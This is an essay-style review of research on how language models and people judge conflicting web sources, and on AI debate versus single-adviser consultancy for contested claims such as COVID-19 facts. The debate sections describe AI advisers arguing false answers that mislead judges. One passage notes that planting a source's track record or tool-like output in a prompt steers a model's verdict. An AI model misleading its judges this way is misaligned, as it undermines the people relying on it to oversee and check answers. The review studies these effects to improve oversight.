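In the long run, the most important assumption in these models may be that the evidence exists before the argument starts. Parties can hide observations but can't create them. On the web, anyone can publish a page, and a debater can quote it accurately an hour later. If supporters of a false claim can always get a supporting page published, the probability of finding one is 1 whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the quotation is no evidence for the claim, however carefully the program checks its wording.

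## How judges weigh sources that disagree

A judge with authentic quotations from two pages, one that answers yes and one that answers no, has to decide which page to believe. The problem is the same whether debaters or a search engine supplied the pages, and it is easier to study without debaters. Researchers have shown contradictory sources to models and to people and recorded what led them to favor one source over another.

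### Five cues

Judges can rarely see whether a source is reliable, so they rely on cues, which are visible features of a page that might correlate with being right. A cue tracks the truth if it appears more often on pages making true claims than on pages making false ones (a likelihood ratio above 1). Five cues recur throughout this research, and each works only under certain conditions.

| Cue | When it tracks the truth | When it misleads |
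|---|---|---|
| Reputation of the source | The source's record covers this kind of claim | Fame stands in for a record, or the record is on another subject |
| Relevance to the question | One of the pages is off the subject | Both pages address the question |
| Style, such as tone, references and statistics | Careless sources can't imitate careful ones | Anyone can imitate them |
| Number of sources agreeing | Each source found out for itself | The sources copy each other |
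| Fit with prior belief | The belief rests on good evidence of its own | The belief is wrong, or came from the same pages |

Of reputation, relevance and style, reputation is in principle the best guide, because a source's past accuracy is evidence about its next claim. But readers seldom have a record of that accuracy, so they rely on how well known the source is. Relevance helps readers rule out pages, but it is a poor basis for choosing among the rest. Scientific style was probably a better sign of accuracy when writing that way took training, but a language model can now do it for any claim.

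A sensible judge considers how well a claim fits prior belief. Suppose the judge gives a claim a 5% chance, and then a source that is right 90% of the time asserts it. The probability should rise to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 32%, so the judge should still think the source is probably wrong. But if the prior came from the same pages the judge is now reading, the judge counts the same evidence twice. A model that read much of the web in training is especially at risk of this.

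### Models reading real web pages

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested which web pages sway a model. They had GPT-4 write contested yes/no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They turned each question into a statement and its opposite, searched Google for both, and extracted the most relevant passage from each page. A model then read one passage for "yes" and one for "no" and answered the question using only that text. A passage's win rate was the share of pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

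The models' answers depended on a passage's relevance to the question and mostly not on its style. In every model except GPT-4, a passage's win rate rose strongly with its similarity to the question. When Wan and colleagues edited the passages, adding a line at the top to say that the text was about the question made a passage win noticeably more often. Adding scientific references or rewriting the passage in a more objective tone had no effect or slightly lowered its win rate.

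Relevance doesn't help a model choose between two passages that are both on the subject. But the models in the experiment had little else to use, because Wan and colleagues had removed the web addresses and dates, so no model could use reputation. Some of the disagreements weren't real. One page placed coral snakes in Africa and another placed them in the southern United States, and both were right, because there are Old World and New World species. The Florida panther was on the brink of extinction according to one page and recovering according to a later one. A judge who had the dates and read carefully could have settled those cases without trusting either page over the other.

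These models are from 2023, so the result is dated, but one detail remains useful. When Wan and colleagues asked the models to rate how convincing a passage was, the ratings had little to do with which passages the models' answers followed, so a model's ratings of its evidence may be a poor guide to how it uses that evidence.

### How repetition overturned a ranking of sources

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) isolates the effect of a source's reputation by using fictional entities. The researchers took 373 invented people, buildings, products and so on, each with a list of attributes, and changed one attribute at a time to an equally plausible value, which gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting records. A model saw both records as plain tables and chose between the two values. Since the entities don't exist, the model could have no prior belief about them, and the table format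 kept writing style from affecting its choice.

The sources were also invented, and included government agencies, newspapers, named private individuals and social media accounts with random usernames. Schuster and colleagues first measured how likely the model was to pick each value with no source named, then attached sources and measured the change. If a model picks a value 50% of the time without sources, and 62% of the time when that value is attributed to a government agency and its rival to a social media user, its preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. They ran every pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first.

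All 13 open-weight models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, preferred a record with a source to one without. They also ranked the source types similarly, with government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 placed both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. Models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Age, gender and academic titles made little difference.

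Schuster and colleagues then compared a government agency with social media users, the sources at opposite ends of the ranking, and varied how the users outnumbered the agency.

| What the model saw against the government's table | Average change in preference | Which side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points | The users |
| One table with both users named above it | 6.2 points | The government |
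| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | The user |

Naming two witnesses above a single table hardly swayed the models, but showing one witness's table twice swayed them almost as much as showing two witnesses with a table each. The models were responding to repeated text far more than to the number of people behind it. People show a similar effect, rating a statement as more accurate after seeing it once before. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking.

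Fine-tuning did better. Schuster and colleagues froze a copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, and recorded its answers when each table appeared once. They trained a second copy to give the same answers when one of the tables appeared twice. The training used only newspapers and individuals as sources, and the tests used government agencies and social media users. Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when government and social media sources disagreed. When the table competing with the government's had no named source, the effect fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government.

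The training restored the models' consistency with their own earlier ranking of sources, but because the people in the experiments were invented, the results can't show whether that ranking leads to true answers. Schuster and colleagues state that no ranking of sources is right in every context. In one of the oldest experiments on credibility, Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer over the newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines, which reverses the usual ranking of institutions above individuals. Teaching a model to disregard a second matching record is right when that record is a copy, but wrong when it comes from somebody who checked the facts independently. The experiments also forced a choice with no room for reasoning, so they provide little evidence about models that think before answering.

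### Current models, when the record is on the page

Several of these gaps have since closed for the strongest models. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on 500 fictional disputes, with each source's track record in the prompt. One source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. They then swapped the two track records, changed nothing else, and counted how often the model's answer switched to the other source. In other versions they repeated a report, or had two messengers deliver reports based on either one original observation or two.

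| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping histories | Effect of repeating a report | Effect of a separate second observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | −23 points | 42 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | −3 points | 35 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 17 points | 27 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 3 points | 75 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | −7 points | 20 points |

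The swap has a best policy, although Zhang and colleagues treat these disputes as having no correct answer. On a two-way question, a source that is right half the time is no more informative than a coin flip. Nothing else separates the two sides, so a judge aiming for accuracy should always side with the source that has the better record, which gives an effect of 100 points. GPT-6 Sol did exactly this. GPT-5.4 could always identify the source with the better record but almost ignored this when choosing a side.

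Repeating a report no longer works as it did on the older open models. Of these five models, only Claude Opus 4.7 moved much towards a repeated report, and GPT-6 Sol moved away from it. All five gave real weight to a second report if it came from a separate observation. However, the prompts stated which reports shared an origin, information that web pages rarely give.

Weak use of a record was partly due to prompting. When Zhang and colleagues restated the facts about the sources next to the question, the swap effect in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 1 point to 26. A rule about how to weigh evidence brought it to 64. In a smaller Qwen model, the effect stayed near zero whatever they added.

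A dishonest party can also claim a good track record for a source. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models followed a source more often as its stated past accuracy rose, including when its answer was false. They were especially ready to accept information that looked like the official output of a lookup tool. This is reasonable given the information in the prompt, but it gives whoever writes the record into the prompt a good deal of control over the verdict. The review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) lists as its first open question which of several conflicting sources to treat as the authority. It recommends testing models on both true updates and plausible false ones, because otherwise a model that has become easier to persuade looks like it has learned to pick good sources.

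### When the judge must already know the source

On the web, a judge usually sees a source's name and has to rely on its own knowledge of the source's reputation. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested this with 132 real news outlets that varied in reliability and popularity. A model answered a numerical question, such as the teacher-to-pupil ratio in Haiti in 1984. The experimenters then told it that a named outlet gave a different figure, between one third and three times the true answer, and asked it to answer again.

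How far the models shifted their answers barely correlated with the outlet's reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07). Larger and newer models were better at resisting false figures but no better at telling reliable outlets from unreliable ones. Models that began with a wrong answer moved away from the truth about as often as towards it (22.1% of all trials against 21.3%).

Ashkinaze and colleagues then asked the models to rate each outlet before reconsidering. The models' ratings agreed only moderately with established ones (a correlation of 0.41), and the models only partly acted on their own ratings (0.46). Rating the outlet first made them more sensitive to reliability, though the correlation with the established ratings was still below 0.1.

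The experimenters assigned figures to outlets without regard to accuracy, so following the better outlet would not have produced better answers in this test. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from 2025, and later models may well be better at judging which outlets are reliable. The finding most likely to last is that models made the best use of outside claims where they needed them least, on subjects where their own first answers were already most accurate.

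### Statistics that cannot be right

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that models are still indifferent to style. Models read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then estimated it themselves. The lone dissenter either just stated a figure, described a plausible method with sound statistics, or described the same method with impossible statistics. In one impossible version, the dissenter reported a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. With a rate near 75%, the correct interval would be about 3.5 points wide.

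Pradhan and Goley scored each estimate 0 if it matched the average of the other sources and 1 if it matched the dissenter. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.68 when the dissenter's statistics were valid and 0.67 when they were impossible. When shown the retention claim alone and asked for a statistical review, it found the flaw every time. So it had the skill but didn't use it when asked to reconcile sources. Technical jargon from the wrong field barely moved the estimates toward the dissenter. These models therefore give weight to a method that suits the question, which is sensible, but also to any precise numbers attached to it.

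Asking models to think critically changed nothing. A checklist naming the exact errors to look for lowered some models' trust in the impossible statistics, but also in valid ones, which Pradhan and Goley describe as blanket scepticism. Their figures are slightly more favourable to the checklist than that description. With it, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics and only from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones, and all three Claude models also separated the two better. But the checklist tells the judge which error to look for, and working that out is most of the task.

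### People who search for the answer

Many guides to misinformation advise people to look things up. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested that advice in five experiments with American participants between 2019 and 2021. Each day the researchers picked popular articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites, usually within two or three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers, usually five per article, rated each one, and their most common rating was treated as the ground truth. Participants also rated the articles, some after being encouraged to search online first and some without that encouragement.

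| Experiment | False articles rated true | True articles rated true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 points | +2.1 points (not significant) |
| 3. The articles from experiment 2, months later | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |
| 4. Covid-19 articles | +6.7 points | +3.0 points (not significant) |
| 5. Separate groups, with searches recorded | +10.7 points | +15.0 points |

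Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in every experiment. The relative increase was 19% in the first. In the second, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false or misleading changed their answer to "true" after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called one true changed their answer to "false or misleading".

The column for true articles matters as much as the one for false articles, because a judge needs to distinguish them. In three of the five experiments, searching raised belief in false articles more than in true ones. People already rated most true mainstream articles correctly, which left less room for improvement. Overall, though, searching made people more inclined to believe whatever they were checking and did little to help them tell true articles from false ones.

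The fifth experiment suggests why. A browser extension recorded people's Google results, and 38% of those checking a false article saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those checking a true one. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results were at least a tenth unreliable, but not among those who saw only very reliable sites. People were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the comparison is only suggestive.

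Search terms strongly affected whether searches returned unreliable sites. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". No search that included "famine" without "engineered" in front of it returned an unreliable site, but 63% of searches that included "engineered famine" did. The people spreading the claim used that phrase, so searching for it led back to them. When the only pages on a subject are bad ones, researchers call the gap a data void. About 9% of searches used the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those returned an unreliable site.

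The fact-checkers agreed with each other only moderately, which weakens the result. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the false articles that would still be rated false if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments. Search engines have also changed a great deal since 2021, so the result may not hold for current ones.

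Other evidence is mixed. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched online, and their rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9 on the researchers' scale. This is the opposite of the effect Aslett and colleagues found, but the study was much smaller and its participants didn't much believe the videos to begin with. Searching may also work better on subjects with plenty of good pages, although Aslett and colleagues' own Covid experiment also found that searching did harm.

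### Looking up the publisher instead

When professional fact-checkers land on an unfamiliar site, they leave it almost at once and open new tabs to find out what others say about the publisher, a habit called lateral reading. *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* contrasts this with checklists such as the CRAAP test, whose questions about a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose encourage close reading of the page itself. This is a problem because the page's author controls most of what a checklist examines.

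Lateral reading, which means looking up a source's publisher, also helps when a claim has been deliberately worded so that searches for it find few independent sources. A search for the publisher is more likely to reach pages by people with no stake in the claim, and it lets judges rely on the publisher's reputation instead of the page's style. It works less well when nobody has written about the publisher, and a known publisher can still be wrong on a particular point.

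Teaching people to assess sources helps somewhat. Across 64 controlled experiments, the average gain was 0.42 standard deviations, and lateral reading did best among the methods compared, but results varied so widely that a new experiment could plausibly show a small loss. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026), a randomised trial with 2,666 adults in Germany, compared training in lateral reading with training in online search. Both brought small improvements in telling trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones, though some were too small to distinguish from chance, and two weeks later the trained groups were no longer measurably ahead. Lateral reading mainly lowered trust in bad sources, online search mainly raised trust in good ones, and neither backfired.

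### A footbridge, open or closed

Suppose a city's website lists a footbridge as open, but three neighbourhood blogs report that it is closed. The city's site has the better reputation, but the blogs outnumber it. Assume the city's site is right about such things 90% of the time, each blog is right 70% of the time, and the judge had no view beforehand.

The city's statement has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 in favour of "open". Each blog has a ratio of 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33 in favour of "closed". If the bloggers found out separately, their ratios multiply to 12.7, which is more than the city's 9, and the probability that the bridge is closed is 59%. If two of them copied the third, the three blogs count as one source, and the probability is 21%.

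The judge usually won't know whether the blogs copied one another or found the story separately. If the two are equally likely, three matching blogs have a probability of 0.5 × 0.7³ + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.52 when the bridge is closed and 0.5 × 0.3³ + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.16 when it is open. The ratio is 3.2, which makes the probability that the bridge is closed 26%. The judge would have to be about 95% sure that the blogs were independent before siding with them. Three independent bloggers will all make the same mistake less than 3% of the time, but three copyists will do it 30% of the time, so even a slight suspicion of copying removes most of the blogs' weight. A fourth blog with the same story would lower the ratio a little, to 3.05, because perfect agreement among more blogs is stronger evidence of copying.

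A careful judge should therefore say that the bridge is probably open, at about three to one, and be ready to change that answer. The 90% figure assumes that the city keeps its website up to date. If the page turns out to be two years old, it might be only 60% reliable about whether the bridge is open today, and the same three blogs would then make "closed" the better answer, at 68%. Before reading any more blogs, the judge should check the date on the city's page and find out whether any of the bloggers has been to the bridge.

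## Debates about contested facts, with and without cited sources

Debaters could help a judge who faces conflicting web pages, or they could make the judge's task harder by finding a respectable-looking page for each answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing which happens in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*.

### COVID-19 claims and a pool that included misinformation

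The experiment used 121 claims about COVID-19, including that talking can launch thousands of droplets small enough to hang in the air for 8 to 14 minutes, and that hydroxychloroquine consistently improves the prognosis of hospital patients. Each claim had to be checkable against reliable sources, and its false version had to be as believable to a non-expert as the true one. The selection rules excluded claims that depend on a date, such as case counts.

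These claims are contested in that members of the public disagree about them, though reliable sources mostly agree. Figures that were once right but are now out of date can't come up. The experiment tests whether debate can lead people to an answer that good sources already agree on when bad sources contradict it.

For each claim, Rahman and colleagues collected the top 15 results from a Google search. They found plenty of pages supporting the true version, but for the false version they often had to search unreliable sites deliberately or look further down the results. GPT-4o, which also played the debaters, expanded the short search snippets into longer passages. The debaters received this pool of factual pages and misinformation in their prompts and could cite whatever they liked. The judges read the arguments but could not open any of the sources.

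The researchers chose 68 American judges from 650 people who had filled in a survey about their beliefs. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics, who believed the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. Each judge first called a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then had to comment in each of three rounds of argument before giving a final verdict. GPT-4o was also the adviser in consultancy. Each protocol produced 448 sessions.

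| Protocol | Right before the arguments | Right after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | +6.9 points |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | −1.4 points |

Debate finished 10 points ahead of consultancy. Judges in the debate sessions were 1.8 points ahead before they read anything, so the arguments account for about 8 points of the lead. Debate also did more than consultancy to match judges' stated confidence to their accuracy.

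Truth's advantage was 40 points after debate by the usual formula, but it was already 26 points before debate. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points, a quarter of the gain for Khan and colleagues' human judges.

### Why a persuasive adviser left accuracy where it was

Although the consultancy result was flat, the advisers changed many judges' minds. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched 74.7% of the time when the adviser was right, while judges who started with the right answer switched 50.7% of the time when the adviser was wrong. Advisers were therefore 24 percentage points more persuasive when they were right, even though nobody contradicted them and judges could not check sources.

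Accuracy didn't rise, because most judges started out right, which gave the wrong advisers more people to mislead. Of 1,000 sessions in which the adviser is right half the time, 193 pair a right adviser with a mistaken judge and 307 pair a wrong adviser with a correct judge. The right advisers correct 144 judges and the wrong advisers mislead 156, a net loss of about one point, which is close to the 1.4 points that Rahman and colleagues measured. The right advisers were 1.5 times as persuasive as the wrong ones, but they needed to be 1.6 times as persuasive to break even.

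Assuming that judges who already agreed with their adviser kept their answers, judges ended up right about 90% of the time when the adviser was right and 30% of the time when the adviser was wrong. Nearly all the harm in consultancy came from wrong advisers, and debate helps mainly because a judge never hears only from a wrong adviser.

The 24-point gap is weaker evidence than it seems that truth is easier to argue for, because it compares different judges on different claims. Judges who started with the wrong answer may have changed their minds more easily because they were guessing, while some who started with the right answer may have known something about the subject. Comparing only judges who began equally confident would partly correct for this.

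The adviser's training may matter too, since GPT-4o may have been as poor a liar as the GPT-4 consultants that Michael and colleagues used.

Advisers arguing for the correct answer may also have had more evidence to cite. Two models labelled the persuasion tactics in each transcript, and both found that these advisers cited conflicting evidence on 52% to 56% of claims, compared with 43% to 48% for advisers arguing for the wrong answer. The latter relied slightly more on appeals to critical thinking, as one would expect if they had less to cite, but the differences are small and the labels came from models.

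### Mainstream and sceptical judges

Judges with mainstream beliefs were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate. The gap was larger for mainstream judges mainly because they did worse than sceptics after consultancy. The two groups were about equally accurate after debate. The reported leads and odds ratios imply that mainstream judges were right about 71% of the time after debate and 56% after consultancy, and sceptics about 69% and 64%.

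Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate may particularly benefit mainstream judges by exposing them to competing evidence and counterarguments. Given the arithmetic above, another possible explanation is that mainstream judges were more often right at the start, so a wrong adviser could talk more of them out of a right answer when no opponent was there to respond.

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), so it may not need either explanation. The sceptics' result matters more to anyone who hopes that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but it is also less reliable, because with roughly 220 sessions of each protocol, chance could easily produce a lead of 4.7 points.

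### What the design does to the estimate

Because GPT-4o had expanded the snippets, the passages that debaters cited were not necessarily in the words of the original pages, although Rahman and colleagues took care that they reflected the source. This could have raised or lowered the judges' accuracy. GPT-4o may have rewritten a crank website in the even tone of a medical summary, removing a cue that judges use and making the false side more convincing. Or it may have toned down the false pages and made them less convincing. The 70.1% is the accuracy of judges who have to trust that claims are attributed correctly, so it is not evidence about debates with verified quotations.

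True pages were easy to find, which probably raised the estimate, since a debater with more material to choose from can make a better case. The researchers also searched unreliable sites on purpose, which lowered the estimate by giving the false side sources to cite, so judges could not see a debater search and find nothing. Which effect is larger will depend on the subject. By the time of the experiment, scientists and fact-checkers had spent years writing about COVID-19, whereas the searches that misled Aslett and colleagues' participants mostly concerned articles only two or three days old. The COVID-19 result should therefore apply better to old, well-documented disputes than to new rumours.

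The choice of judges almost certainly made debate look more effective than it was. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Judges differ a good deal in skill. In Michael and colleagues' debates between humans, the better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time, and the best two judged 36 debates between them without a mistake. Some of that is luck, since some judges would score higher than others by chance even if all were equally skilled.

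By a rough calculation, selection may explain a third of debate's lead, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. If the 17 judges who dropped out had been right only 50% of the time in consultancy, the other 51 must have been right 63.3% of the time, which shrinks debate's lead from 10.1 points to 6.8. For the lead to disappear, the 17 would have had to be right less than 30% of the time, which is hard to believe.

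The debate judges had also had practice, since each had already sat through an average of six or seven consultancies on the same subject and seen how fluently GPT-4o could argue. No group did the two protocols in the opposite order. Comparing the 51 judges' debates with their own consultancies would correct for selection, but correcting for practice would require reversing the order for some judges. Allowing for the 1.8-point head start as well, a lead of 5 to 8 points seems a fairer guess than 10.

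The first version of the study used human judges only for COVID-19 claims and tested climate claims with model judges. The published version adds human judges for climate claims. Rahman and colleagues report that debate's lead was 4% to 10% across the two subjects. The lead on COVID-19 was 10, so the lead on climate must have been closer to 4. A lead of 4 points would be too small to distinguish from zero, even with as many sessions as in the COVID-19 study.

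### Models that play a sceptic

Rahman and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge, with and without a persona based on details such as a human participant's age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. After a debate, GPT-4o judges without a persona were right 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as the humans. Those with a persona were right 77.3% of the time, or 78.5% when the debaters also knew the persona and could tailor their arguments to it. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 70.7% after debate, 19 percentage points more than after consultancy.

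It is odd that a model became more accurate when it played a particular person, sometimes a sceptic, and the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. In the GPT-4o sessions, the debaters and judge were the same model, so the only extra information the debaters had was the pool of sources.

After the same debates, a model judge without a persona agreed with the human judge 67.9% of the time. If each were right 70% of the time and their mistakes were independent, they would agree only 58% of the time. Humans and models therefore tend to make mistakes on the same claims, so model judges are a reasonable substitute for people in experiments but a poor check on a human's verdict.

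### Debaters with no sources to cite

The debaters in the study by Carro and colleagues had no sources to cite. The researchers wrote statements on ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). Each topic had ten subtopics, with a true and a false statement for each.

The statements are related, so one general mistake leads to several specific ones. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. The researchers asked participants about the general belief first and balanced the groups so that about half of the judges started with the wrong belief.

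Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant judged one debate, which avoids the practice effects in Rahman and colleagues' design.

The study included 507 people spread over five conditions. The headline rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from the people who judged a debate alone. The percentages imply that there were 92 of them, and that 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. The rise is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but improving on 41.3% is a lenient test, because accuracy would rise to 50% even if a debate merely confused everyone into guessing at random. A better test is whether judges end up above 50%. With 92 people, the margin of error around 57.6% runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes 50%.

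The rest of the study gives better support. In two other conditions, people read a debate and gave their verdicts before discussing the question with others. Those verdicts can be added to the 92.

| What the judges did after the debate | People | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Discussed it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
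| Discussed it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| All three groups together | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |

With 324 judges, the margin of error around 58.6% is about 53% to 64%, so debate did lead people towards the truth. But the average gain is 10 points, not the 16 given in the abstract.

With consultancy, judges' accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their confidence rose. As in the COVID-19 study, a single AI adviser of unknown honesty left people no more accurate than before.

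Judges were more often right after a debate when they were confident. Carro and colleagues found that 61.3% of the verdicts they analysed for this were correct, compared with 75% of those with a stated confidence of at least 85. Only 27.6% of the verdicts had confidence that high. Khan and colleagues' judges, who saw checked quotations, were right far more often when they felt sure.

Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a subtopic the debate had not covered, to see whether correcting one belief would help correct others. For example, a judge who had read about 1970s policy might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. Accuracy was 58.4%, about the same as for the debated subtopic, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

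Group votes that combined individual verdicts, weighted by confidence, were 45.8% accurate before the debate and 65.3% accurate after it. Pooling verdicts this way helped more than discussion after the debate, which added almost nothing.

### Judges who already know the answer

The model judges in the same study pose a different problem because most of them already knew the answers. The table gives their accuracy before and after debate, first with no instructions about what to believe and then with beliefs the researchers wrote into the prompt.

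| Judge | No planted beliefs: before | After | Planted beliefs: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 52.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 52.5% | 53.8% |

The same debate can raise the accuracy of one group of judges and lower that of another, because judges who start out mostly right have few mistakes to correct and many right answers to lose. Suppose a debate changes the minds of 40% of mistaken judges and only 20% of correct ones, which is a strong result for the truth. A group that starts at 41.3% accuracy, like the people who judged alone, rises to 56.5%, while a group that starts at 85% falls to 74%.

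When judges start at 85% accuracy, a debate has to win over mistaken judges at almost six times the rate it misleads correct ones to leave accuracy unchanged. The contrast between humans and weaker AI models in the study's title may therefore reflect the judges' starting accuracy as much as how well they judged.

The changes are also small. GPT-5.2's gain was 11 answers out of 198, and Claude Sonnet 4's loss was 12 out of 190. The researchers wrote the statements and no outside expert checked them, so with differences this small, a few wrong labels would matter.

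One result does look like a real failure of judgement. Reading the debates lowered the score of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%, erasing the whole benefit of its prior knowledge.

In most of these tests, the prompt told the model judge to hold the true general view of a topic half the time and the false one the other half. This was meant to make the judges start out wrong some of the time, and it lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then significantly improved accuracy for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but barely changed it for the other three judges.

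Claude Sonnet 4's average results combine opposite effects. Debate raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the prompt gave it true beliefs and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when the prompt gave it false ones, so in both cases it moved further toward its starting beliefs. Consultancy had the reverse effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% for judges given true beliefs and raising it from 11% to 21% for judges given false ones. A debate always includes an argument for what the judge already believes, which gives a judge inclined to keep its view a reason to do so. A lone adviser who disagrees with the judge doesn't supply that argument, which helps when the adviser is right and hurts when it is wrong.

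Gemini 2.5 Pro made the largest correction in the study, but its accuracy with false beliefs in its prompt rose only from 3.5% to 20.2%.

The judges' assigned views may not be beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 85% of the questions correctly before the prompt told it to think otherwise, and presumably the prompt did not remove that knowledge. The prompt told judges to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may have interpreted these instructions as contradictory. A judge that keeps a false answer may have found the arguments unpersuasive, or it may be following the instruction to answer from its assigned point of view.

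The conditions with planted beliefs are therefore best read as tests of whether arguments can override an instruction. This matters because a deployed judge may well have a slanted prompt. These conditions are weaker evidence of whether debate can teach a judge something it doesn't know, which the hidden stories were meant to test. Testing that would require facts the model judge could not have learned in training, such as events after its training data ends.

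### An earlier comparison with retrieved passages

Before either of these studies, Si, Goyal and colleagues compared AI explanations with source passages in a single experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023). Eighty crowdworkers checked factual claims, some by reading passages that a search system had retrieved and others by reading a language model's explanation of why the claim was true or false. People with explanations worked faster and were about as accurate, but they trusted the explanations too much when the explanations were wrong.

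The researchers then had the model explain both why the claim might be true and why it might be false, and showed people both explanations. This resembles a debate with one round and no rebuttals. The paired explanations reduced the undue trust, but people were no more accurate with them than with the passages alone. Showing passages and explanations together didn't improve on the passages alone either.

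Debate compares less well with letting people read the sources themselves than it does with consultancy. A person who can read the sources may not need debaters, at least when the passages are short and relevant. Rahman and colleagues' judges could not open any sources, so their study does not show whether 70.1% is better or worse than the same people would have done with the 15 search results and no debaters.

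### What would isolate the effect of sources

On the headline figures of the two recent studies, debate added 16 points without sources and 7 points with them, but this gap can't be attributed to the sources because the studies differed in other ways. One used GPT-4o and the other a much stronger model. Their subjects also differed, since people have firm opinions and some knowledge about COVID-19, but hardly anybody has views about mirror life. One study's judges had been picked for their diligence and had practised, while the other's had not been selected this way and had no practice.

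Starting accuracy also matters. Rahman and colleagues' judges started with 36.8% of their answers wrong, and Carro and colleagues' 324 judges started with 51.5% wrong. In both studies, debate removed about a fifth of that error. The match is probably a coincidence, but it shows how much the apparent effect of sources depends on the measure used.

Taken separately, the studies support two conclusions. People can gain from a debate in which nobody cites sources, and misinformation in the source pool does not cancel the gain, at least when good pages are plentiful. Neither study set out to measure how much the sources contributed.

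Answering it would take one experiment with the same claims, debaters and pool of judges throughout, and random assignment to one of four conditions.

1. The debaters have no sources and argue from what they know.
2. The debaters have a pool of sources and cite them.
3. The judges read the same debates as in condition 2, with the citations and quotations removed.
4. The judges read the same debates as in condition 2, with each source's name swapped for another of the same apparent quality.

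Conditions 2 and 3 differ only in whether the judge sees the evidence. Conditions 1 and 3 differ in whether the debater had it. This could matter even if the judge never sees a citation, because a debater with a source may get its facts right more often. Swapping the source names shows whether judges use what they know about particular sources or merely respond to the presence of a reference. If judges are as accurate with the wrong names as with the right ones, the correct names aren't helping them.

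Each condition would also need a consultancy version, since a lone adviser may gain more from citations than a debater who faces an opponent. Another group should read only the sources, as in Si and colleagues' study. Quotations should be copied word for word from the published pages, and the share of unreliable pages in the pool should vary from none to a majority. Judges should start near 50% on the claims, and each judge should see one debate.

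An experiment needs about 1,400 judgements in each condition to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference, such as 65% versus 70%. That is three times as many as Rahman and colleagues had for each protocol. Testing whether sources help debate 5 points more than they help consultancy would take about twice as many judgements in each condition. Human judges are expensive at that scale, and model judges, though cheaper, would have to be ones that don't already know the answers.

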